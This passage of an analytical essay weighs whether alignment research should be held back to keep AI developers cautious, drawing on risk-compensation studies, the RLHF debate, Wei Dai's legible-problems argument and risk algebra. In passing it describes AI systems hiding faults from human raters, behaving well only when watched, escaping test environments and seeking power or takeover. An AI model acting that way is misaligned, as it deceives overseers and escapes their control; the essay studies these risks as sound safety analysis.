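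The timing of the laws also makes their effects hard to measure. Illicit fentanyl, an opioid far stronger than heroin, was spreading through parts of the country in the same years. If it reached a state around when a naloxone law took effect, the law would appear to have done less good than it did. Doleac and Mukherjee found some evidence that the laws had encouraged fentanyl use, but a state whose overdoses were rising also had more reason to pass a law.

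Other researchers found that the laws saved lives. Using death records from 1999 to 2014, Daniel Rees and colleagues found in *With a Little Help from My Friends* that states with a naloxone law had 9–11% fewer opioid-related deaths and no increase in the recreational use of prescription painkillers. Rahi Abouk, Rosalie Liccardo Pacula and David Powell (2019) compared strong laws, which let pharmacists supply naloxone on their own authority, with weaker ones. Under the strong laws, fatal overdoses fell by roughly a quarter in the second year and by about a third later. The weaker laws had no clear effect, perhaps because few people got naloxone through them.

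Alexander Walley and colleagues (2013) followed 19 Massachusetts communities that trained people to recognise an overdose and gave them naloxone. Compared with periods when a community had no programme, overdose death rates were 27% lower where a few people had enrolled and 46% lower where many had. The communities did not adopt the programmes at random, so other differences might explain part of the reduction. Still, the larger reduction with higher enrolment would be hard to explain if riskier drug use had cancelled out the programmes' whole benefit.

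Opioid users also have good reasons not to rely on naloxone. It can bring on severe withdrawal, and an unconscious person needs somebody else to give it. Even Doleac and Mukherjee did not conclude that states should stop supplying it. They wanted health officials to prepare for the behaviour it might encourage.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere, but it would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes the warming. Some people worry that the mere prospect of it weakens support for cutting emissions. This resembles the fear that promising alignment results will make AI developers less careful before anyone knows whether the methods work.

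Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz (2016) gave more than 650 people in Germany a chance to spend real money on reducing emissions, after telling some of them about particle injection. Those who had been told about it spent more, apparently because the technology alarmed them. Hearing about a drastic remedy may have convinced them that the problem was serious.

However, people's reactions depend on how a technology is described. In an experiment with Americans by Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues (2019), people who read that geoengineering was a major solution worried less about climate change and gave less support to cutting emissions. A text that presented it as a disaster also lowered support for emission cuts. Presenting it as a small part of the answer had the smallest negative effect. For alignment, this would favour describing a new method modestly over keeping it secret.

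Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline (2022) had groups play a game in which they had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to ordinary prevention. The others kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to contribute less and so didn't use it, which made everyone worse off. Somebody who withholds an alignment method because others might become careless could make the same mistake.

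All three experiments tested individuals who had little to gain from emissions. A government that wants to postpone expensive climate policy or an oil company that wants to keep selling oil has a much stronger motive to exaggerate what geoengineering can do. Experiments on volunteers can't rule out such exaggeration, and AI developers are more like the oil company than the volunteers.

Researchers disagree about whether to restrict research on solar geoengineering. Frank Biermann and colleagues (2022) called for an international agreement in which governments would agree not to fund its development, permit outdoor experiments or deploy it. They argue that no fair system could govern its use worldwide, and that speculation about it gives governments and companies an excuse to delay emission cuts. In 2021, the US National Academies had recommended a research programme of $100–200 million over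 five years so that any future decision would be based on knowledge of the side effects. Wagner and Merk also support research.

Opposition stopped a well-known Harvard project to release a small amount of material from a balloon. The researchers suspended an equipment test in Sweden in 2021 after the Saami Council and environmental groups objected, and abandoned the experiment in 2024. Public objections had stopped the researchers most willing to listen to them, while Make Sunsets, a start-up that sells "cooling credits", had begun releasing sulphur dioxide from balloons with far less scientific preparation.

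### Locks for a rival's nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working unless someone enters the right code. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe to prevent an ally, a rogue officer or a thief from using the weapons. The United States then had to decide whether it wanted its enemies to have the locks too.

In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, gave a public speech at an arms control conference describing the locks designed to prevent unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons. An accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States had good reason to want the Soviet Union to adopt similar locks. Fear of an accident might have made Soviet commanders more careful with unlocked weapons, but American officials preferred that the weapons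 be locked.

The United States has not always shared the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The *New York Times* reported in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) that the Clinton administration declined to share the technology with China in the early 1990s, and that the Bush administration later withheld it from Pakistan. American officials worried that sharing it might break the law and reveal too much about how American weapons worked. Pakistan, in turn, worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that disabled the weapon. The United States still spent almost $100 million on other help, such as training and equipment to guard Pakistan's nuclear sites.

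In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that the technology itself affects such decisions. A country can convey a simple safety idea in a speech, but sharing a complicated device requires long contact between experts who must trust each other not to steal secrets. Alignment methods vary in the same way. Some can be explained in a published paper, while others would require a company to show a rival how it trains its models.

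Locks could also encourage risk compensation. A state that stores its warheads in pieces because it fears theft might assemble them once it had reliable locks, which would let it fire them faster. But in the American cases, officials' reported reasons for withholding the locks were secrecy and law, not a wish to keep China or Pakistan afraid of their own weapons.

### The treaty to stay vulnerable

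The United States and the Soviet Union once agreed to leave a danger in place. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which both countries promised not to build a defense of their whole territory against nuclear missiles. Each could defend two sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each site, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one site.

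The argument against missile defence resembles the argument for holding back alignment research. A missile defence protects people, but it could also encourage a country to strike first, destroy most of its enemy's missiles on the ground, and count on shooting down the rest. The enemy would therefore build more missiles to get through. If both sides stayed vulnerable, neither could gain by attacking, and neither would need more missiles to overcome the other's defence.

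The treaty depended on each side knowing what the other was doing. Interceptors and their huge radars are visible from space, and both countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide interceptors or radars from them. They also set up a commission to discuss suspected breaches. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in a place where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

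A researcher who quietly withholds an alignment result does not create this assurance. Rivals cannot observe research that nobody did, and they have promised nothing in return. An agreement between AI companies or states to cap their systems' capabilities, with inspectors to check, would resemble the treaty much more closely than leaving alignment unsolved would.

The ABM Treaty left each superpower exposed to a deliberate attack, which the other could choose not to launch, whereas unsolved alignment leaves everyone exposed to an accident that nobody chooses. The superpowers tried to prevent accidents rather than rely on them as a source of caution. In September 1971, eight months before the treaty, each agreed to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launches.

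Mutual vulnerability did not end the arms race either. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, so both countries put several warheads on each missile and their arsenals kept growing.

### From familiar risks to an unfamiliar one

The other participant in the 2024 forum exchange thought we could learn "approximately nothing" about AI from comparisons with seat belts. Companies can build AI systems without understanding them, and a single failure might be impossible to recover from. Research might then fix only the known problems, as Wei Dai fears, and lower the perceived risk much more than the actual risk. On this view, developers and governments are the people to watch, and they are more like carmakers and regulators than drivers.

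The participant who had brought up seat belts replied that none of this showed risk compensation would be large. They added that if everyone working on safe AI stopped today, the world would advance AI capabilities almost as fast.

The road and overdose studies support that reply up to a point, since most of them found an offset smaller than the safety gain. But drivers face small risks repeatedly. They have near misses, see wrecks by the roadside, and can slow down after a fright, so experience may correct them when a safety device makes them overconfident. Even with tens of thousands of deaths a year to count, economists still disagree about the size of the offset after five decades.

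AI developers may share one large risk with everyone else, and they have no record of past catastrophes to estimate it from. The breaches of 2026 were something like a near miss for them, but an escape from a test environment is weak evidence about whether a far more capable system would escape for good. An offset as small as NASCAR's would preserve most of the benefit of alignment research, while one as large as Formula One's in the 1960s would cancel it. The research would be harmful only if the offset were larger still, as in Trammell's model of a developer with no limit on its speed.

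## Which alignment research could be held back, and who would do it instead

The weak version of the argument for holding back applies only to alignment research that leads to earlier deployment. For example, a method that keeps an AI sales assistant from inventing discounts removes an obstacle to selling it, whereas a theorem about idealised reasoners probably doesn't change any release dates.

Holding back research to encourage caution makes sense only if nobody else is expected to do it. If a company does the same research three months later, the knowledge arrives three months late and developers and states are cautious for at most three months longer.

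### Problems that leaders understand

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) sorts safety problems by how well leaders understand them. Leaders understand a legible problem well enough to delay deployment over it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to follow or commonly overlooked, so leaders may well deploy without a solution.

His examples of legible problems include models that say they want to wipe out humanity and models that help terrorists build bioweapons. He suggests that xAI's most legible problem is probably "wokeness". He gave no examples of illegible problems in the post because most readers would not see why they were problems. When readers pressed him for some, he pointed to a list of open questions for philosophers and to the unsettled state of morality.

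Solving a legible problem could do harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose leaders understand only one problem, the legible one, and will release a powerful system as soon as researchers solve it. A second, obscure problem would make the release fatal if it were still unsolved, and researchers have a 10% chance of solving it each year. If they solve the legible problem after five years, there is a 41% chance that they have solved the obscure one too. If the legible problem takes eight years, that chance is 57%. Solving it three years sooner therefore raises the chance of a fatal release by 16 percentage points.

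If the leaders understand the obscure problem, they will wait for both solutions. Wei Dai therefore thinks getting people to understand an obscure problem is almost as good as solving it. He also thinks it is better than working on the solution directly, because a company may never adopt a solution to a problem it doesn't recognise.

Work on a problem can turn from helpful to harmful once leaders understand that problem, if there are others they still don't understand. Wei Dai wants researchers to move on at that point, though their careers and institutions will push them to stay. He similarly criticizes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, for concentrating too much on takeover by misaligned AI. He thinks an alignment breakthrough would then destroy MIRI's public case while other dangers remained.

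### Objections to Wei Dai's argument

Some readers distrusted any argument against plainly good work, and some doubted that visible problems halt anything. Wei Dai answered the doubters by restating his claim to cover only the safety problems that do hold up deployment. This keeps the argument valid but narrows its conclusion, because if only a few problems hold up deployment, only research on those few can do harm in this way.

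Other readers questioned the line between legible and illegible problems. Leaders often only partly understand a problem, and research on it may make them understand it fully. Leaders and researchers also differ in what they find obvious. One reader suggested that people who study current models already see themselves as following Wei Dai's advice, since they work on faults that executives haven't noticed yet. On this view, the two camps mostly disagree about which problems are obscure.

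A problem may also be obscure because it doesn't matter much. The reader who doubted the halt assumption feared that the post would draw scarce researchers from urgent problems to "fruitless navel-gazing". This reader argued that many philosophical questions could wait until after AGI if people could still correct the system, but granted that someone would then have to decide when and how to correct it, and that public pressure might turn right answers into wrong ones.

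Another reader pointed out that a catastrophe could also begin during training or testing, when delaying the release would not prevent it.

One reader who had been thinking about how to stop people from using AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons reported caring slightly less about the problem after reading the post. That is a real drawback, because such an attack could kill a great many people, and nobody can measure the extra caution that results.

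### What easier problems teach

Wei Dai anticipates a reply from Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, that people may have to learn to align systems they can supervise before they can align systems too capable for them to supervise. If so, solving the legible problem is a step towards solving the less legible one.

In the example above, suppose that work on the legible problem raises the yearly chance of solving the obscure one from 10% to 20%. Researchers would then have a 67% chance of solving it within five years, compared with 57% from waiting eight years. The disagreement therefore depends on how much the easier work teaches researchers about the obscure problem, and it doesn't have to teach them very much to be worth doing, since the break-even point is a yearly chance of about 16%.

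Wei Dai doubts that the harder problem depends so heavily on the easier one. He also asks whether some problems are even more obscure and so safer to work on. A commenter said that progress on legible problems often makes the hidden ones worse, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the main example. A model trained on people's ratings might learn to hide its faults from the raters, which would leave fewer visible problems and the same hidden ones.

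### The dispute over RLHF

RLHF is the best historical test of whether researchers should have held something back, because it began as alignment research and ended up in a hugely popular product. Christiano worked on it from 2017 to 2020, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

Two months later, Christiano (2023) defended his decision in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He thought the simplest plausible approach to alignment was to have people evaluate a system's actions and train the system to take the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might turn against people too quickly for them to respond. He intended RLHF as a base for better methods, and he did not regard every improvement to it as progress on alignment.

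In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to commercial use. The critic wrote that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. The critic attributed at least half of this effect to RLHF.

Christiano thought the $10 billion figure was far too high until he learned how broadly the critic was defining AI investment. The critic put the total for 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2–5%. Christiano guessed that this might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the money drawn in by ChatGPT would be spent more directly on AGI than most AI investment is.

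Both ranges describe the whole effect of ChatGPT. If RLHF accounted for half of that effect, its share would be four to eight weeks on the critic's figures. On Christiano's figures it would be much less than four weeks, because he believed OpenAI could have made a very similar product by training on examples of good dialogue. These are guesses by two people with a stake in the answer. But even the higher guess is only a matter of months, for a method that became about as commercially important as any in alignment research.

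Christiano and the critic also disagreed about who would have done the work otherwise. The critic said that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have built its own RLHF system. But DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human ratings, two months before ChatGPT appeared, though Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on that project, had earlier worked with Christiano at OpenAI. Christiano believed that John Schulman, whose team he credited with ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman cared about safety and might have avoided the method if someone had argued forcefully enough that it would speed up commercial use.

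Microsoft's Sydney chatbot was then some evidence. The critic relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method after RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable". If the guess was right, the alternatives to RLHF were clearly worse in early 2023, even though they had scored about as well as RLHF on ordinary tests. The Sydney case doesn't show how long the alternatives would have stayed worse, or how long a company with so much money at stake would have gone without RLHF.

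Christiano made one concession that favours delay. Most of the methods he had hoped to build on RLHF did not work well even with GPT-3, the 2020 model that came before ChatGPT. He had expected some of them to start working with a much smaller model, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He wrote that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches suited to smaller models, and he thought this the most compelling argument against the value of his work. The argument is about timing, and it holds only because others would have developed RLHF anyway.

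RLHF may also have made people more afraid of AI. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact to a large gap between what language models could do and what people thought they could do, a gap that would have closed eventually. Another commenter expected the sudden progress to make ordinary people more worried and more willing to support regulation. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The leading laboratories did not pause, but a chatbot that millions of people could use had spread more concern than a less usable one could have.

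### Warning signs as a thermostat

A forum post written after the Hugging Face attack gives a different reason to doubt that preventing visible failures does much good. When an AI system fails in public, companies, governments and voters worry more and put more effort into safety. That effort makes failures rarer, so people worry less and the effort slackens. This feedback keeps safety effort near the level that seems right for the failures people have seen, so outsiders who prevent a failure also prevent some of the effort it would have caused.

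Suppose each safety project prevents one incident a year, and each incident leads companies to start three projects. If outsiders add eight projects, companies eventually drop six, leaving two more projects and two fewer incidents a year. Most of the outsiders' work has replaced work that companies would have done in response to incidents.

But the same adjustment by companies also offsets much of the effect of holding research back. If outsiders withdraw eight projects, companies add six, and only two more incidents occur. The post's author partly accepts this, suspecting that research which reduces warning signs may be harmful, but only slightly. In the author's view, doing less of it may lead to small early incidents that prompt companies to prevent bigger ones.

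The author expects the pattern to hold only until AI systems can take over the world. After that point, inadequate safety would probably result in a takeover, and nobody could respond by trying harder. The author hopes that a very large but survivable incident comes first and pushes governments into a treaty.

The thermostat can also fail well before that, because it responds only to failures people see. A system that behaves well only because it knows people are watching would cause no alarm. The author acknowledges this and adds that the response can be late and uneven. Problems can build up unnoticed and then appear all at once, and governments may do too little or too much.

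The events of 2026 fit the first half of the loop, since the summer's breaches led to pauses and repairs. There is less evidence for the second half, in which effort declines as incidents become rarer. Anthropic delayed its next model in November without a new incident, which suggests that concern can last at least a few months after the event that caused it.

Some research hardly affects how many failures people see. The author's examples are ambitious alignment methods that might matter only for far more capable systems, and ways to verify that countries are keeping to a treaty. The author would rather fund those than work on aligning current models, which reduces warning signs now and may do little for later systems. Christiano's view of easier problems implies the opposite about work on current models, because researchers learn from it.

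### What companies would do anyway

The same post argues that an AI company will pay for safety work as long as another dollar spent on it earns at least as much as another dollar spent on capabilities. Safety work protects the company's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation. If an outside researcher does something the company would have paid for, this mainly saves the company money, most of which it will probably use to race. The author considers this harm minor because safety budgets are small. By the same reasoning, if the researcher refuses to do the work, the company will pay for it and it will appear a little later.

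How much alignment research a company would do depends on the kind of research, as *When is AI safety research harmful* explains. A firm that sells a language model has a strong incentive to pay for research that stops the model from making racist remarks, though the fix may not help with any other safety problem. Theory about how agents reason, or about how several AI systems might fail together, could help anyone who builds advanced AI. No company can charge the others for it, so the market is likely to provide too little.

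Outside researchers have the least power to hold back the alignment research that does most to bring products to market. They could delay theoretical work for years, but most of it does not speed up deployment, so delaying it would not make anyone more cautious.

The post does describe an exception. Theory might supply the last step that makes a nearly general AI profitable, while alignment as a whole remains very hard. Companies would not have done that work, so whoever did it would bear much of the responsibility for an unsafe release. But such a result is hard to recognise in advance, and it might also supply the last step towards a safe system.

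The effect of another alignment project also depends on how much research came before it. If safety is all or nothing and the problem is very hard, one more project will barely change the chance of success but may still help make a dangerous system marketable. If researchers are already close to a solution, the same project could be decisive. If failures come in degrees, every project reduces the damage. People who want to hold research back on these grounds would have to know how hard alignment is, which alignment research is partly meant to find out.

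Even a single method can include both work that companies would do anyway and work that they wouldn't. One commenter on the RLHF dispute suggested that safety researchers should leave the basic method to capabilities researchers, who needed it for their products, and study the problems it would not solve. Another replied that safety researchers might try versions that companies wouldn't bother with, such as Redwood Research's attempt to achieve an extremely low error rate in the model that predicts human ratings.

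Outsiders also have less to withhold than they once did. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, AI researcher David Krueger says many of his colleagues feel they must join a company to work on the most advanced models. Some company employees report having little more access than academics, but the best models still belong to the companies. The article also says researchers post preprints partly so that nobody publishes the same idea first, so they apparently expect that someone else would soon discover a result they left unpublished.

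### One publisher is enough

Researchers who agree to keep a result private also face what the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone.

Suppose 11 teams independently discover an alignment method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each team estimates the effect and publishes if it expects a benefit. If each has an independent 16% chance of wrongly expecting a benefit, there is an 85% chance that at least one of them publishes. If the teams voted and all obeyed the majority, the chance of publication would be below 1%. But teams that work in secret may not know about each other.

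Once one team has published, the others can't undo it. The chance of publication is lower if the teams think alike, because they then tend to be right or wrong together. It is much higher if they have other reasons to publish, such as a career, a grant or a belief that good research belongs to everybody.

This arrangement also protects good research. If publishing a result would be beneficial and each of the 11 teams had a 16% chance of wrongly withholding it, at least one would almost certainly publish. A small group can therefore hold back a result, whether wisely or not, only when few others can find it.

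### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems might now also find alignment results that people hold back. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that proposed training methods and data to make other models behave better. The work came partly from Anthropic's fellowship programme. The agents tried to improve a model's scores on several safety tests at once without losing much of its general ability.

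Chen and colleagues had the agents work on reducing ten alignment failures, such as deception, that public tests can already measure. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had not been trying to do better on, to audits of the model's behaviour over longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents off with ideas from human researchers did not make them more successful.

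If that last finding holds more widely, experienced researchers could all stop working on failures like these without slowing the research much. A company could have its own agents do the research, and would not need to publish anything.

The agents had a great advantage, though, because somebody had already defined each failure and built a test for it. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact reports a less encouraging result in *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026). The team built software to speed up its own alignment research with AI, but the software did not make the researchers more productive. It did help them collect examples of how automated research goes wrong.

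Automated research therefore seems strongest on problems where progress is easy to score, which are also the problems leaders are most likely to understand. Since machines may soon do much of this legible work, human researchers have a reason to choose obscure problems even if they reject Wei Dai's claim that solving legible ones does harm. But automation also makes his worry more urgent, because a company with thousands of agents could solve the problems its leaders understand long before anyone persuades them that others exist. If the agents produced high scores without making the model much safer, the company would also overrate its progress.

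### Four ways to hold research back

Researchers can hold back alignment research by not doing it, by postponing it or its publication, or by sharing it only with people they trust. Governments or whole professions could also declare a moratorium. These options differ in how much they keep from AI developers and how much knowledge is lost.

| Form | What developers go without | What knowledge is lost | How it is likely to fail |
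|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | Only what nobody else would do | All that the researcher would have learned | Someone else does the work |
| Delaying | The result, for a limited time | What others would have built on it meanwhile | Someone else finds it first |
| Secrecy | The result, while the secret lasts | Outside criticism and further work | A leak, a theft or a second discovery |
| Public moratorium | Potentially a whole area of research | Most of what the field would have learned | Companies do it as product development |

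Abstaining from the research is usually the worst choice, because the researcher gives up all the knowledge they would have gained, while developers miss only the part that nobody else supplies. If people worried about AI also refuse to work at AI companies, the companies will hire others, and a smaller share of their staff will care about the danger. A commenter under Wei Dai's post argued that the fear of advancing capabilities had scared people away from new and concrete ideas about alignment, and had slowed progress on obscure problems more than it had slowed capabilities. Another commenter thought the harm from advancing capabilities was larger, but admitted that the question would be very hard to study objectively.

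Delay does less harm if the researcher decides in advance what would end it. One alignment researcher described a rule for ideas that anyone building AGI would have to discover. The researcher keeps such an idea private, continues to think about it, and discusses it openly once somebody else has published it. This gives the researcher a head start on the safety questions without making the idea public any sooner. The rule suits ideas that would mainly help developers build more capable systems, but it is much less suitable for a working safety method, because every system deployed during the delay goes without it. The researcher admitted that these choices were stressful and never knew whether they were right, but still preferred making them to following a blanket policy.

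Stafford and colleagues suggest sometimes waiting to share a safety result until it is good enough, which is also a form of delay. Research can continue in the meantime, but improving a method often requires other people to test it, so a team that waits for a finished result may wait much longer than it planned.

Keeping alignment research secret preserves more knowledge than not doing it, because the people who hold the secret can build on it. MIRI has long kept some of its ideas private. A researcher outside the institute remarked that nobody could tell whether MIRI was being too careful without knowing the secrets. Outsiders also can't find mistakes in a method they haven't seen, and its inventors may miss them. If an AI company holds the secret, secrecy doesn't keep that company cautious, because it can use the method to speed up while its rivals race with less safe systems.

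A public moratorium would hold back the most research, since it could stop the most optimistic team from deciding for everybody. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when Paul Berg and others asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The pause lasted until attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in February 1975. But the biologists used their pause to work on safety, whereas a moratorium on alignment research would delay that work while dangerous AI experiments continued.

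Holding back alignment research would also be hard to reverse. *When is AI safety research harmful* recommends continuing safety research while its value is uncertain, because stopping a research programme is easier than starting one. A reader replied that stopping can be very hard once people are paid to do the work. Both may be right, since researchers can resist a moratorium for years and then, if they lose, move to other jobs. Rebuilding the field might take longer than a frightened government would wait.

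A moratorium on alignment research would have to apply inside AI companies too, where much of the research happens. Teaching a model to follow instructions is both alignment research and ordinary product development. To enforce the moratorium, inspectors would have to examine how each company trains its models and forbid much of what makes them useful. A government with that much access and authority could limit the capabilities of new models directly and let alignment research continue.

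## The accident risk if racing continues

Even researchers who could hold back important alignment research would not know how AI developers and governments would react. The race might slow, which would lower accident risk, or it might continue with developers knowing less about how to control their systems. Holding back therefore reduces the overall risk only if the race is likely enough to slow, and simple algebra shows how likely that must be.

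### The break-even point

The bet involves three possible levels of accident risk:

- p0 is the risk if researchers hold back and the race slows.
- p1 is the risk if they do the research and racing continues.
- p2 is the risk if they hold back and racing continues anyway.

Let q be the chance that racing continues despite the holding back. The accident risk of holding back is then

q × p2 + (1 − q) × p0.

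If racing is certain to continue once the research is done, the accident risk of doing it is simply p1. Holding back therefore lowers accident risk only if

q < (p1 − p0)/(p2 − p0).

Suppose p0 is 5%, p1 is 15% and p2 is 30%. These numbers are invented, as are any others here without a named source. The limit is then 10/25, or 40%, so holding back lowers accident risk only if it has a better than 60% chance of slowing the race. Holding back lowers the risk from 15% to 10% if q is 20%, but raises it to 20% if q is 60%.

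This version favors holding back the research, because it leaves out the chance that developers might slow down even if the research goes ahead. Suppose that chance is 20%, and that accident risk would then be 3%, a little lower than p0 because developers would have both the research and the time. The accident risk if the research goes ahead falls to 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 3%, or 12.6%, and the limit on q falls to about 30%.

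The next table changes one number at a time. A higher limit favours holding back.

| Change | Limit on q if research makes racing certain | Limit on q if research leaves a 20% chance of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30% |
| p2 is 45% | 25% | 19% |
| p2 is 20% | 67% | 51% |
| p1 is 8% | 12% | 8% |
| p1 is 25% | 80% | 62% |
| p0 is 1% | 48% | 40% |
| p0 is 10% | 25% | 13% |

The limit is most sensitive to p1. If developers use most of a safety gain to move faster, p1 is close to p2 and holding back adds little accident risk. If p1 is higher than p2, as it can be for Trammell's developer with no cap on its speed, holding back lowers accident risk whatever q is. If p1 is below p0, holding back can't lower accident risk even if it is certain to slow the race.

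Complacency could also raise p1. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that apparent success in aligning AGI might lead governments and companies to relax. They compare this with how decades without a nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence could never fail.

Estimates of these risks vary widely, and they don't all measure the same thing. Gan lists estimates that range from 75% in the AI Futures Project's scenario, to one forecasting group's 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, to medians of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers. But multiplying all three risks by the same factor doesn't change the limit on q, so an optimist and a pessimist can agree on the limit if they agree on the ratios between the risks.

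In Gan's scenario, racing laboratories face a 75% chance of catastrophe with ordinary safety research, and 89% if the research is a quarter less productive. If a common rule slows all of them, the chance is 7.4% even with the less productive research. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a limit of about 83%, so holding back research would lower the chance of catastrophe if it had a better than 17% chance of bringing about such a rule. If a rule already had a 20% chance with the research done, holding back would have to raise that to more than about 34%.

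That condition is much easier to satisfy than the one in the invented example, because racing in Gan's scenario is nearly as deadly with the research as without it, and the common rule removes most of the danger. But Gan's model includes no way for weaker safety research to lead to such a rule. Anyone who uses these figures to argue for holding back the research has to explain how a more frightening race would lead to a binding agreement to slow it.

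Even if nobody holds back alignment research, AI developers and states may also be more likely to pace themselves than people who talk about an AI race assume. Rendall and colleagues think it far from clear that the United States and China are already racing to superintelligence, and they see no sign yet that China is determined to reach it. If they are right, there is less need to slow alignment research to keep developers and states cautious.

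### Misuse and conflict

The formula counts only accidents, so it understates the case for holding back. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that aligned AGI carries a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. A small group with a near-monopoly on aligned AGI could have more power than any existing technology provides. If many people had access, any of them might try to subjugate the rest.

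Suppose the chance of catastrophic misuse is 10% if researchers do the research and racing continues, 4% if they hold back and racing continues, and 2% if holding back slows the race. Assuming at most one of the two disasters happens, adding these to the accident risks raises the total from 15% to 25% in the first case, from 30% to 34% in the second, and from 5% to 7% in the third. Holding back then lowers the total risk if q, the chance that racing continues anyway, is below 67%, rather than 40%. Including the 20% chance of pacing, with a 5% misuse risk in that case, makes the limit about 54%.

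Misuse matters even more to someone who thinks accidents are unlikely. Dividing the three accident risks by five and leaving the misuse risks unchanged gives a total, if racing continues, of 13% with the research and 10% if researchers hold back. Holding back then lowers the total even if it frightens nobody, because AI systems stay less useful to people who would abuse them.

The size of the accident risk depends partly on whether misaligned AGI would try to take power. The standard argument that it would is that power helps with almost any goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the objections that a modest amount of power might do just as well, since grabbing more has drawbacks, and that AGI might act on a mix of learned habits instead of pursuing a single goal. They reply that disempowering humanity might take little effort for a sufficiently superior system, and that a system made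 of habits could still plan, or could have learned the habit of seeking power. They call the argument credible but don't claim it is established.

They don't recommend leaving AGI misaligned either. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, but that alignment methods don't have to in principle. They favour making systems harder to manipulate, AI control (measures that limit the damage a system can do even if it is misaligned) and, above all, good governance. Their argument supports choosing alignment projects carefully much more than it supports slowing the field.

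Aligned systems could also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI might find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence. A state that expected its enemy to gain either capability might strike first. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the available countermeasures. But they point out that mistaken fears could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

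Holding back might also raise the risk of misuse. If the researchers who hold back work mostly in countries or companies that would use AI responsibly, somebody less scrupulous may align a powerful system first. If the misuse risk when researchers hold back and racing continues is 12% rather than 4%, the limit on q falls again, from 67% to 51%.

### A race that starts again

The formula assumes that a slowdown lasts. If the race resumes while alignment research is still behind, accident risk returns to roughly p2. In the first example, the 40% limit then applies to the total chance that the race continues or resumes. If a slowed race has a 20% chance of resuming, q must be below 25%. If it has a 40% chance, holding back alignment research cannot lower accident risk, even if doing so is certain to slow the race at first.

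A short slowdown also reduces the risk much less than a long one. In Gan's scenario, the best common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6%, but it delays the laboratories by more than four years. The best rule that delays them by no more than 12 months lowers the chance only to 47%.

In Gan's equations, the risk depends heavily on what researchers do during a pause. In the reference case, all capability research stops for a year just before the dangerous period, safety research continues, and nobody adds computing power. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 40%. Gan took the 40% from the AI Futures Project's judgement about a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The results below apply the same equations to other kinds of pause and assume that normal safety research resumes when the race does.

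| Safety learning during the year's pause | Catastrophe if computing power stays fixed | Catastrophe if computing power keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40% | 52% |
| Half the normal rate | 57% | 70% |
| None | 76% | 87% |

If no one learns anything about safety during the pause, it doesn't help. It adds a year of exposure to existing systems, and then the same race resumes. If companies keep buying chips during the pause, the accident risk is considerably higher than the 75% they would have faced without pausing. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the laboratories get through the dangerous period in about 11 months instead of 18 and have less time to learn how to make their systems safe.

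A moratorium on alignment research would probably resemble the middle row more than the bottom one. Gan assumes that half of the normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, so some would continue. The benefit of the pause would shrink from 35 percentage points to 18 if computing power stayed fixed, and from 23 to 5 if it grew.

In this model, a laboratory that has lost a year of safety learning would have to learn twice as fast to catch up within the next year. Because more computing power brings diminishing returns, it would need to devote 45% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. Even if it devoted all of its computing power to safety, catching up would take about seven months.

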